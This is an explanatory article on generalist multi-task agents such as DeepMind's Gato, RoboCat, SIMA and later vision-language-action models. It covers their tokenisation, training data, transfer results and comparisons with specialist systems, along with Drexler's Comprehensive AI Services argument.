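# Generalist multi-task agents, from Gato to vision-language-action models

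## What would it take for one model to replace many task-specific systems?

A generalist agent is a single trained neural network that performs many different kinds of tasks, such as playing video games, captioning photographs, holding a conversation and moving a robot arm. For most of the history of machine learning, engineers built a separate network for each task, such as playing a particular game or making a particular factory movement. The best-known early attempt to combine these abilities was DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Next came vision-language-action models, which are networks that already handle images and text and are trained further on robot recordings so that they can control robots. Since at least 2023, researchers have also let general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, choose a robot's movements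 directly, and since September 2026 they have done so with far stronger models.

Language models already do the work of many older text systems, so most of the doubt about using one model for many tasks concerns action and control, where a wrong output can cause physical damage. Whether one model can replace many there depends on what "one model" and "replace" mean.

### A robot arm and three blocks

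In one of Gato's tests, which serves as a running example here, a robot arm has to put a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The blocks are plastic and oddly shaped. The controller receives two small camera images and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper twenty times a second for twenty seconds. Each time, it sends back a velocity for the gripper and a command to open or close it. The controller isn't given the blocks' coordinates, so it has to locate them from the images.

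That controller is a policy, a function that takes in observations and outputs the next action. Here the function is a neural network. In their survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, c), the probability of each possible action aₜ at moment t, given the history hₜ and the context c. The history is what the robot has observed and done so far. The context specifies the job, for instance through a sentence, a picture of the goal or a description of the robot. Many current policies predict a short run of future actions, known as an action chunk, in one pass, and the robot executes it before the next prediction.

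A specialist is a system trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks. A network that only ever puts red on blue is a specialist, and it hardly needs c. A generalist policy is one set of network weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs many tasks, with a prompt or instruction selecting among them. If c changes from "red on blue" to "blue on green", or to "describe this picture", the same weights should produce suitable behaviour. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), similarly divides today's robot policies into specialised networks that turn camera images into movement and generalist vision-language-action models.

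A policy's embodiment is the body it controls, with its joints, cameras and commands. Embodiment matters because the same output number moves different arms in different ways.

Imitation learning is one of the two main methods for training a policy. Developers collect demonstrations and adjust the policy's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. They do this by maximising the average of log π(a* | h, c), where a* is the action that the demonstrator took. The demonstrator can be a person steering the arm by remote control or another program that already stacks well. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes learning from demonstrations as the dominant approach to robot control.

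Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The policy acts, a reward signal scores the result (say, one point when the red object rests on the blue one), and training shifts the weights towards behaviour with a higher expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗRₜ]. The factor γ, usually a little below one, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. Because learning this way takes many failed attempts, developers often train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to a physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real. Gato learned to stack objects from recordings of an agent that had already been transferred this way.

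Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained network on a smaller, more specific set of data. Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to stack a blue object on a green one, a task that was not in its original training data. They used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations on the real robot arm, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and then trained Gato further on those.

The last term is the token, the small unit into which a language model divides its input and output. In text, a token is a word or part of one. Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Foundation Models in Robotics* that images can also be divided into tokens, as patches, and so can robot actions. For example, a designer can divide the range of gripper speeds into a thousand steps and number each one. A network can then predict a movement the way it predicts a word, which makes it possible for the same network to chat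 and stack objects.

### Drexler's case for many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a form of advanced AI that does not need a single all-purpose agent. Drexler called it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The report defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another piece of software. Driving, designing, planning, conversing and stacking blocks are all services, and a vision component that locates the blocks for a motion component also provides one. Broad services call on narrower ones, and developing new services is itself a service.

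Drexler wrote that the C in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), so CAIS doesn't predict that AI as a whole will stay narrow. The disagreement is over whether a single agent must have all of that ability.

One reason to expect individual services to have bounds is that clients want them that way. A typical service exists "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A block-stacking job, for example, ends when the blocks are stacked. Drexler adds that any ability a task doesn't need still takes up memory, training time and running time, so developers who optimise for efficiency will remove it. An efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

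Drexler also expected machine learning to divide by subject, as human learning does. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so human specialists learn them in parallel. Research at the time seemed to support this view, as researchers were struggling to get any benefit from training one network on several games, even similar ones. Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. For example, he found it implausible that reinforcement learning on one network would be the best way to produce a system that both converses wittily and drives skilfully.

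Drexler still saw a place for broad learning. He thought that open-ended, exploratory learning could produce skills for bounded tasks, and that human-like training was arguably necessary for adaptive physical skills. He also thought broad knowledge could help with a narrow task. A translation system gets better if it has learned some chemistry and sport, though its job is still only to translate text. One case in his report now looks like early evidence that one model can replace several. A Google translation network handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than the single-pair version (278 million), and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models.

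Drexler pictured services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with larger tiles for more general services. A generalist policy would be a large tile, and his report sets no maximum size. But he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system over the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean on that scale.

A network with hundreds of skills does not by itself refute CAIS, because it can still do one bounded job per request. Whether it then counts as one agent or a bundle of services is a separate dispute. Generalist policies can, however, weaken the forecast's argument from cost, which works only if spare abilities are a burden. If learning to caption photographs makes a robot arm better at stacking, a developer who cares about cost has a reason to keep the captioning ability. Four years after the report, Drexler conceded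 that it had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models had shown that a single general technology can provide many distinct ones, though developers still adapt those models to particular tasks with further training and prompts. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, keeps the wider picture. It holds that compound systems with many components have become dominant, and it assigns the execution of plans to specialised systems with bounded tasks.

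### Three things that people call "one model"

Reed and colleagues distinguish a network's architecture from its weights, a distinction that much of the publicity around generalist agents blurs. The architecture is how many layers the network has and how they connect, while the weights are the values it learns in training. Two networks can have the same architecture but entirely different weights.

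A laboratory can use the same architecture for every task but train it from scratch each time, so that one copy stacks blocks and another plays Pong. Reed and colleagues noted that this was the more common practice by far in reinforcement learning up to 2022, and that the best board-game systems also worked this way. Some agents did share weights across tasks, but only within a single domain such as Atari games. Sharing an architecture saves design work but not data or training, and the operator still ends up with as many networks as tasks.

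With shared weights, a model uses the same parameters for every task. Gato meets this standard in its basic form, and a "generalist policy" must meet it too. If ten copies of one network are each fine-tuned for a different job, somebody has to store, test and load ten sets of weights. This is an efficient way to produce specialists, but a result obtained with such copies shouldn't count as one model doing ten jobs.

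A robot may be sold as one product, with a single app and a single name, while several networks run inside it. A language model might turn "tidy up" into "red on blue" and pass that to a separate motion network. Many recent robots work roughly like this. In dual-system designs, a large, slow model interprets the scene and a small, fast one moves the robot. In hybrid control, a language model directs or corrects a learned controller. From the outside, such robots can look the same as one that uses shared weights for every task. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) explicitly includes a service that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, so the success of such a robot would support CAIS at least as well as it supports the generalist model.

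### Four tests

"Replace" is just as loose a word. A generalist could displace specialists because it matches them, because it makes each new skill cheaper, because it can do things nobody trained it for, or because it is practical to run. These are separate achievements:

- **Parity.** On each task, the generalist does as well as a good specialist for that task, with the same body and under the same conditions.
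- **Transfer.** Training on some tasks improves performance on others, or reduces the data they need. When training on one task harms another, the term is interference.
- **New tasks without new training.** The network carries out an instruction for which it had no dedicated training data. Firoozi and colleagues call this a zero-shot capability.
- **Speed and cost.** Actions arrive quickly enough for the robot and cheaply enough for whoever pays for the computing.

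Parity with specialist systems is easy to measure badly, although it sounds like the simplest of these criteria. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Some studies instead give partial credit, for example for picking up the red block and then dropping it, which produces higher scores. The number of trials matters as much. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, while 120 successes in 200 narrow the range to roughly 53% to 67%. The choice of specialist also matters, because matching a poor one proves little.

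A large enough network might match specialists on a hundred tasks without any transfer between the tasks. The operator would then maintain one network instead of a hundred, but would still need just as many demonstrations. Whether transfer appears seems to depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Reed and colleagues tested for transfer in 2022 by withholding four tasks from a smaller version of Gato and then fine-tuning on them. For a simulated assembly task, pretraining on every kind of data gave the best results, while pretraining on text and images alone hurt performance. For the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained version.

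In the blue-on-green experiment, Gato's earlier training clearly helped, even though every stacking demonstration in it showed red on blue. After fine-tuning on the 500 demonstrations, with some simulated ones mixed in, Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real arm. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato still needed the new demonstrations, though. Reed and colleagues would have preferred to show it an example in the prompt and leave its weights unchanged, but its context window was too short to hold an informative one. The 60% success rate also doesn't establish that Gato can match a specialist, because one trained on far more than 500 demonstrations might do much better.

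A generalist policy that carries out three in ten instructions it has never met before passes the new-task test, which no block-stacking specialist could, but a factory that stacks the same blocks all day would still buy the specialist. A household, where the jobs change from day to day, might well prefer the generalist.

A single model must also run fast enough for every task it takes over. At twenty decisions a second, a robot arm's controller has 50 milliseconds for each, unless it predicts several actions at a time, and larger networks take longer to run. Reed and colleagues limited Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot in real time. They expected a larger version to perform better, and an Atari-only network of the same size outplayed Gato at Atari, so the speed requirement made it harder for Gato to match specialist systems. In 2023, Firoozi and colleagues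 still listed slow computation among the main obstacles to using large pretrained models on robots. The delay matters less when a robot is moving a block, which stays where it is while the model computes, than when the robot has lost its balance and is falling.

The work of building a generalist model includes producing its training data, which can require specialists. Gato learned its simulated control tasks from recordings of specialist agents, most of which still outperformed it. Anyone who wanted to add another game by the same method would first have to train a specialist to play it.

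## How does Gato run games, captions, chat and a robot arm on one network?

Gato treats every task as predicting the next token in a sequence. In an Atari game the next token is a button press, in a caption it is a piece of a word, and in block stacking it is one number in a command to the robot arm. Google DeepMind (2022) announced the system on 12 May 2022, with 604 tasks in its training data. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it learns by imitation, so little in it was new. Reed and colleagues' contribution was to collect an unusually wide range of data and convert it all to one format.

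### From a joint reading to a token number

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A standard tokeniser splits it into word pieces, from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Already whole numbers, so they stay as they are | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint readings, velocities and other continuous values | Squashed into the range −1 to 1, cut into 1,024 bins, then shifted up by 32,000 | 32,000 to 33,023 |
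| Images | Cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order | None |

Gato converts each numbered token to a vector using a table learned during training. For image patches, a small image-processing block instead computes a vector from each patch's pixels. Button presses and text share the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so token 3 can mean a joystick direction or a fragment of a word, and the network must infer which from the surrounding tokens.

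Continuous values take the most work. Suppose a sensor on the robot arm reports a joint angle of 2.5 radians, which lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Gato squashes it with a mu-law formula, a kind of logarithmic scaling that engineers also use to compress audio:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(|x|μ + 1) / ln(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256.

For x = 2.5, the top of the fraction is ln(251) ≈ 5.525 and the bottom is ln(25,601) ≈ 10.150, so F(2.5) ≈ 0.5444. The range from −1 to 1 holds 1,024 bins of equal width, or 512 per unit. Since (0.5444 + 1) × 512 ≈ 790.7, the reading falls into bin 790, counting from zero. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,790.

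The constant M sets the largest value the format can represent. A reading of 256 maps to exactly 1, and Gato clips anything larger. The logarithm makes the bins much narrower near zero. A bin next to zero spans only 0.0002, while token 32,790 covers all angles from about 2.46 to 2.51 radians, a span of 0.05. This suits a format that must represent both tiny joint movements and large velocities from dozens of simulated bodies.

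Actions need no squashing, because every environment in Gato's data already defines them between −1 and 1. A gripper velocity of 0.5 goes to bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. The paper is slightly inconsistent about observations. Its main text describes squashing only out-of-range values, while its appendix describes squashing every continuous observation. The appendix version makes more sense, since under the main text's version, readings of 0.5444 and 2.5 would get the same token.

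Robot researchers still use this kind of binning. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) treats it as a standard baseline and credits it with one advantage, that any sequence of the right length decodes to a valid movement. But the sequences are long because each number in each action takes one token. A chunk of 50 future actions with seven numbers each would need 350 tokens, and the first few would describe only part of the first action.

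### Why Gato predicts only text and actions

Game and robot episodes run in time order, and each time step contains the observation tokens, then a separator, then the action tokens. For a caption, the image patches come before the words. Chat is text that the network continues.

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σₗ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁; θ),

summed over all the sequences in a batch. Here sₗ is the token at position l, and p is the probability that the network assigned to it after reading everything before it. The mask m(l) is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore reads camera images and joint angles but pays no penalty for failing to foresee them.

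Gato's training loss counts only text and action tokens and masks out observations, because the environment supplies the observations when Gato is running. The robot's cameras deliver the next image whether or not the network could have predicted it, but the network has to produce the next word or gripper command itself. Image patches also have no token number to serve as the correct answer. The mask discards a lot of potential training signal. An Atari screen takes up about 20 patches, so with the separator and the button press, only about one token in 22 counts towards the loss.

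Reed and colleagues didn't test whether predicting observations would have helped. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a smaller open-source model built on Gato's ideas. The model was trained on six games and simulated control tasks, with a weight of κ on observation prediction in the loss and 1 − κ on action prediction. It reached 94.5% of the expert score without observation prediction and 99.1% at κ = 0.005, across 100 evaluations per task, but at κ = 0.5 the extra objective seemed to hurt performance. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind's successor to Gato, kept Gato's treatment of joints and actions but gave image patches token numbers too. It performed better when the network also predicted the image five steps ahead. Gato's mask therefore looks like a reasonable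 simplification that gave up some performance.

### A demonstration as the instruction

Nothing described so far specifies which task Gato should do. In Atari, Gato can identify the game from the screen, since Pong doesn't look like Boxing. But many of the simulated robot tasks use the same arm, sensors and action format, and "press the button" and "open the door" can look much alike at the start.

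Reed and colleagues used prompts rather than identification numbers to show Gato which task to do. They began 25% of the training sequences with a piece of another episode that the same source agent had produced on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, to show the network the finished task, and half came from random points. At test time, the operator supplies a recording of a successful attempt, such as a robot arm stacking a red object on a blue one, and Gato then attempts the same task.

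Demonstrations also protect against a less obvious failure. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In those recordings, the opened box always contains the prize.

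Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability ½. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice like any other recorded action, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, because P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = 1 in its training data. The true probability is still ½. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about the prize's location θ, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½.

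Without a prompt, Gato could make the same mistake with doors and buttons. A random early movement towards the door would enter its context and then count as evidence that the task is to open the door, whatever the operator wanted. A demonstration reveals θ before the first action, and Ortega and colleagues show that the two calculations then agree. Reed and colleagues cite this work to support their use of prompts.

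Prompts probably matter more in some domains than in others. Gallouédec and colleagues evaluated their model without prompts, and it usually identified the task anyway. It failed completely on some simulated arm tasks, such as one with a basketball. They suspect the model could not identify the task in those cases, but they did not confirm this.

### The network and its control loop

The largest Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, in 24 layers that each represent a token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. It processes at most 1,024 tokens at once. Reed and colleagues trained it for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, or roughly 520 billion tokens, which took about four days on a large block of Google's AI chips. They kept the model small by the standards of 2022 language models so that it could be used for real-time control.

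At deployment, the stacking arm runs through the same cycle twenty times a second:

1. The software converts the demonstration into tokens and places them at the start of the sequence.
2. The robot sends its camera images and joint readings, which the software converts and appends.
3. Gato samples the action one token at a time. The arm's command has five numbers, four for the gripper's velocity and one for opening or closing it, so this takes five tokens, each of which depends on those before it.
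4. The software reverses the binning to recover the five numbers and sends them to the arm.
5. The arm moves, and the cycle resumes at the second step.

Captioning and chat use the same sampling procedure, except that the output is text and no robot answers back.

The 1,024-token window is Gato's tightest constraint. A stacking attempt lasts 400 steps, so a single demonstration would overflow the window even at three tokens a step, and a step with two camera images needs far more. By default, the prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of the demonstration, and new observations soon push it out of the window. Reed and colleagues eased this problem, only at deployment, by letting the network reuse stored internal results from earlier tokens. RoboCat has the same token limit and uses 64 tokens for every image, so Bousmalis and colleagues put its memory at about three time steps.

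Later designers found ways around the limit. Gallouédec and colleagues compress each moment into two vectors, one for the observation and one for the action, which fits 19 times as many Atari steps into the window. At every step, *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the 19 moments most similar to the present one, and puts only those moments and their actions in the context. If the closest match is very close, the agent mostly copies its action. Otherwise, it relies more on the network's own prediction. The agent can therefore take on unseen games and simulated robot tasks with its weights unchanged, which Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to do but could not achieve.

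### Where the training data came from

Control tasks make up 596 of the 604 tasks and 85.3% of the training mix. They include Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, grid worlds with written instructions, simulated bodies that walk or swim, and the block-stacking arm, both simulated and real. The other 14.7% comes from eight vision and language datasets. The largest, at 6.7% of the mix, is a collection of web pages, books and other text. The rest pair images with captions, articles or questions.

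These percentages are design choices, and they differ greatly from each dataset's share of the available data. One set of simulated bodies with randomised shapes supplied more than half of all the control tokens, so without weighting, Gato would mostly have been a network for simulated bodies. That set made up only about 3% of the mix. The 51 standard Atari games supplied less than a thousandth of the tokens but 9.5% of the mix, so Gato trained on its Atari recordings about forty times over and on only a small fraction of the simulated-body set.

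People wrote the text and took the photographs, but specialist systems produced most of the control data. For each Atari game, Reed and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for 200 million steps and recorded episodes as it learned. For many tasks, they kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could sustain. In the grid worlds, the expert was a scripted program that could see the whole map. Training one network on the output of others is called distillation, and Gato's training distilled experts for several hundred tasks into a single set of weights.

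The stacking data took even more steps to produce. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) first trained an expert by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it could read the exact position of every block. They then trained a student that received only the camera images and joint positions available to the real arm's controller. The student acted in a simulator with randomised colours and physics, and the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The student then moved to the physical arm, and Gato was trained on recordings of such agents. The whole project involved more than 54,000 stacking attempts on real robots.

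Gato learned by a cruder method than its own teacher had, copying stored recordings with no expert to correct it. Lee and colleagues had found that copying recordings worked significantly worse than correction, because a student's small errors take it into situations that the teacher never entered and so never demonstrated. *REGEN* (2026) describes the same gap in the training of language models. But correction requires the student to act during training, so Gato would have needed hundreds of environments and their experts running alongside the network.

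Oliver Sourbut concludes in *Gato's generalisation predictions and experiments I'd like* that Gato is "no more general than the collection of experts" it was distilled from, and that it mainly demonstrates that one network can hold many skills if the inputs are easy to tell apart. He guesses that the network first recognises which task it faces and then routes the input to what is effectively a separate skill. Nobody had looked inside Gato to check, but its extra speed in learning to put a blue block on a green one suggests that at least closely related skills share something. For the tasks in Gato's training data, the criticism seems only partly right to me, because distillation can also free a skill from what its teacher needed. The original stacking expert could never have run on a real arm, because it depended on block positions that only a simulator can provide.

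The need for specialist teachers comes from the training method, and later systems reduced that need. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned RoboCat on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, let the resulting copy practise on real robots, and added its recordings to the training data for the next RoboCat. The specialist in this loop is a temporary, fine-tuned copy of the generalist, although RoboCat's data also included recordings from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

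Developers of language models have adopted a recipe much like Gato's. They train one copy of a model on mathematics, another on coding and so on, then distil the copies into a single model. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), however, describes a merged model that did no better than one distilled from the best single specialist, and that gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates to the shared weights. The paper proposes rescaling each subject's feedback, which addresses the same balancing problem that Reed and colleagues handled with their percentages.

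*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) applies distillation to the short, delicate phases of a task where a vision-language-action model tends to fail. Small specialist models learn those phases through reinforcement learning and then teach the large model, partly by suggesting better actions in situations it reached by itself. The resulting single model succeeded in all 30 trials on each of six real-robot tasks, though the 95% confidence interval for any one task includes a true success rate as low as 88%. The robot runs without the specialists, but the developers still had to train them first.

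## How did Gato and later game-playing agents compare with specialists?

Gato usually scored below the specialists whose play it had copied, though often not by much. Reed and colleagues ran it 50 times on each simulated control task and put the average on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the expert for that task. A score of 50% is therefore halfway between the random and expert scores, not a 50% win rate. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Eight of the 604 are vision and language datasets with no expert score, so the proportion was slightly higher for control tasks alone.

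Gato's results varied a lot by domain. On BabyAI, the grid worlds with written instructions, it exceeded 80% on all but three levels. On the hardest level it scored 75%, while two published networks trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%. Coming close to the weaker network is respectable, since Gato's data had only about 100,000 episodes per BabyAI level on average. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato exceeded 80% of the expert's score on 35 of 45 tasks but 90% on only three.

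For block stacking, Reed and colleagues compared Gato with a published single-task network that had also learned by imitation. A real robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, using shapes that were missing from the training data, and Gato made 200 attempts with each set of shapes. On three of the five sets, Gato succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts, against 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the single-task network. Only the middle gap looks larger than chance, so training on hundreds of other tasks seems to have hurt Gato's stacking little or not at all. The agent that had produced Gato's demonstrations was better at stacking than both. Gato matched it only after fine-tuning on ten recordings with the test shapes, and overtook it after 100 to 1,000.

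### An Atari network of the same size

Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues then trained a second network, also with 1.18 billion parameters, only on 51 Atari games, and it reached that level in 44 of them. In the other seven, the experts that supplied the training recordings also scored below the human average, so the Atari-only network did about as well as could be expected from imitation.

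This "specialist" still plays 51 games with one set of weights, so sharing weights among dozens of games evidently didn't cause Gato's weaker results. Gato did worse when its weights also had to handle mazes, robot arms, captions and chat. In at least 21 games, the recordings were good enough and a network of that size was large enough to reach the human average, but Gato fell short of it.

One explanation is that Gato's 1.18 billion parameters were too few to learn every task at full quality. Another is that it trained on too little Atari data. The 51 Atari games made up 9.5% of its training mix, so an Atari-only run of the same length would include about ten times as many Atari examples. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

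Reed and colleagues thought the result suggested that a larger Gato might close the gap, and they also proposed reinforcement learning on the stored recordings. They had trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored clearly higher after the same amount of training data. Copying a fixed set of recordings also roughly limits how well a network can perform, and the Atari-only network had nearly reached that limit, so a bigger generalist would have had a fixed level of performance to match. But the trend is an average over all control domains and stops at 1.18 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much larger Gato would have needed to be.

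A specialist could also be much smaller than Gato. Reed and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, only on Meta-World's 50 tasks, and it succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts on average.

### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

A generalist that trails the specialists could still be useful if it learns new tasks faster. Reed and colleagues tested this by withholding four tasks from the 364-million-parameter version's pretraining, then fine-tuning on them. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the training data, on data from the same domain only, on text and images only, and no pretraining.

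| Withheld task | Pretraining on everything | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Best result, slightly but consistently ahead of same-domain data | Worse than no pretraining |
| Gathering apples in a 3D maze | No better than pretraining on mazes alone, which was already near the maximum score | Helped |
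| Atari Boxing | Seemingly worse than no pretraining | Seemingly worse than no pretraining |

The network's inputs explain part of this pattern. In the cart and assembly tasks, it receives numbers and no images, so training on captioning is of little use. The maze looks enough like a natural scene that training on photographs helps. Boxing looks unlike anything else in the data, which Reed and colleagues give as the reason for its result. Even pretraining on the other Atari games didn't help. Earlier research had also found transfer difficult in Atari, because the games differ in controls and strategy as well as graphics.

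The blue-on-green stacking test gave the strongest evidence of transfer. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. That network consistently moved towards the blue block, and sometimes picked it up and placed it on the green one, but almost never produced a stable stack. Gato's earlier training probably gave it the fine control needed to finish. Reed and colleagues also added simulated demonstrations to the fine-tuning data, which worked best at 10% of the mix.

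All these tests required changing Gato's weights, because its context window was too short for it to learn from a demonstration in the prompt. In early trials in new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a demonstration in the prompt than with no prompt. Each new skill therefore required a separate fine-tuned copy of the network, and the original Gato still couldn't do the task.

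### The argument over scale in 2022

Reed and colleagues ended their paper by predicting that performance on all tasks, including dialogue, would rise with more parameters, data and computing. They wrote that by scaling up "this same basic approach, we can build a useful general-purpose agent". Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, went further on Twitter within days of the announcement, writing "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He meant more by scale than adding parameters, since his list of what remained included larger and safer models, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data.

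Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied in his essay *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that researchers were using enormous amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence, and that larger models were still unreliable in ways that people are not. Such critics could point to Gato's own samples. Its three captions for one baseball photograph described a player pitching, a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and a player at bat with a catcher in the dirt. Sourbut's objection about distilled experts concerned Gato's generality rather than its reliability.

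Gato's scaling curve covers only tasks it had trained on, so it only weakly supports a claim about general agents, which depends on whether bigger models also get better at new tasks. Reed and colleagues found that larger versions learned to stack new shapes from fewer simulated demonstrations, but the Boxing results show that this kind of benefit was not automatic. They also acknowledged that no dataset of actions matched the scale of the web's text, but hoped that online video could help fill the gap.

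### Going beyond the recordings

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, published another Atari generalist in the same month as Gato. Gato had trained mostly on good episodes, while this network, with 200 million parameters, trained on everything that 41 games' worth of agents had done while learning, from clumsy beginnings to expert play. Plain imitation of such data would reproduce the clumsiness too. The network therefore learned to predict the return, meaning the total future reward, before it predicted each action. During play, it samples a return R with a preference for high values, according to

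log P(R | history) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low), with κ = 10,

and then picks an action that fits this return. The first term keeps the target plausible and the second pushes it upwards. This method beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games.

The network reached 126% of human level on an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the games, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. So a distilled generalist can outperform its data if it can distinguish good play from bad. Networks trained on one game each scored even higher. Lee, Nachum and colleagues also found that pretraining helped on five withheld games when they fine-tuned on only 1% of the usual data for each. This seems at odds with Gato's failure on Boxing, but Reed and colleagues tried only that one withheld Atari game, and it may have been an unlucky choice.

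Jack of All Trades (JAT), an open-source model that Gallouédec and colleagues built in 2024, has about a sixth of Gato's parameters and showed a similar pattern of results. It reached 99.0% of the expert's score on BabyAI and 84.8% on simulated walking and balancing tasks, but only 65.5% on Meta-World and 14.1% on Atari, where it still beat the average human in 21 of 57 games. By a cruder average, JAT scored 31.1% on Atari and Gato 30.9%, but the two projects used different experts, so Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution with the comparison. The choice of expert can greatly affect these percentages. In the game Asterix, JAT's expert scored about 3,700 points, while a leading specialist from 2019 scored about 999,000.

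### When the generalist beat the specialists

DeepMind's next game-playing generalist outperformed specialists, reversing the usual result. The SIMA Team's *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, an agent that watches the screen of a 3D game and follows short instructions, such as "go to your ship", with keyboard and mouse commands. It learned from recordings of people. The team also trained a separate agent for each of seven environments, using only that environment's recordings. SIMA outperformed these specialists by 67% on average, with a statistically significant lead in all seven environments.

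This is probably because 3D games have much more in common than Atari games do. Walking downhill, finding a red object and grabbing something with the left mouse button work in much the same way in most 3D games. The team also trained agents on all but one of the environments and tested them on the one left out. In *Goat Simulator 3*, such an agent did about as well overall as the specialist, though it was better at skills that many games share and worse at actions peculiar to that game.

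These specialists, however, had the same design as SIMA and less data, so they don't represent the best agent that anyone could build for one game. SIMA did worse than experienced players on a selection of tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, succeeding 34% of the time compared with their 60%. The judges were strict and failed both SIMA and people for doing something irrelevant first.

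*SIMA 2* (2025), from the same team, replaced most of that design with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general language model. The team fine-tuned it on human play and then used reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players in the training games, though it remained weak at combat. These players had to meet the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them.

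The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never trained on, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. In *Minecraft*, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. First-time human players succeeded in roughly 19% of attempts on a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% in *ASKA*, so *SIMA 2* describes the agent as approaching the level of a new player. The paper cautions against making much of the comparison, because people mostly ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called the work an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded and that playing in real time from visual input alone is "hard mode".

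Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. At the end of 2025, scale in text and images had not by itself produced an agent that could play with a keyboard and mouse. After the game training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Flash-Lite by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% in mathematics and 19.5% in science. *SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, but losing almost a fifth of a science score is substantial interference for a model meant to be a generalist.

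### Unfamiliar games in 2026

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that playing many games with one set of weights and handling a game outside the training data are separate tests. Much of the 2026 work is about the second. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video covering more than 1,000 games. A program built for the project extracted the players' actions from the videos, an approach close to what Reed and colleagues had hoped for. On unseen games, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

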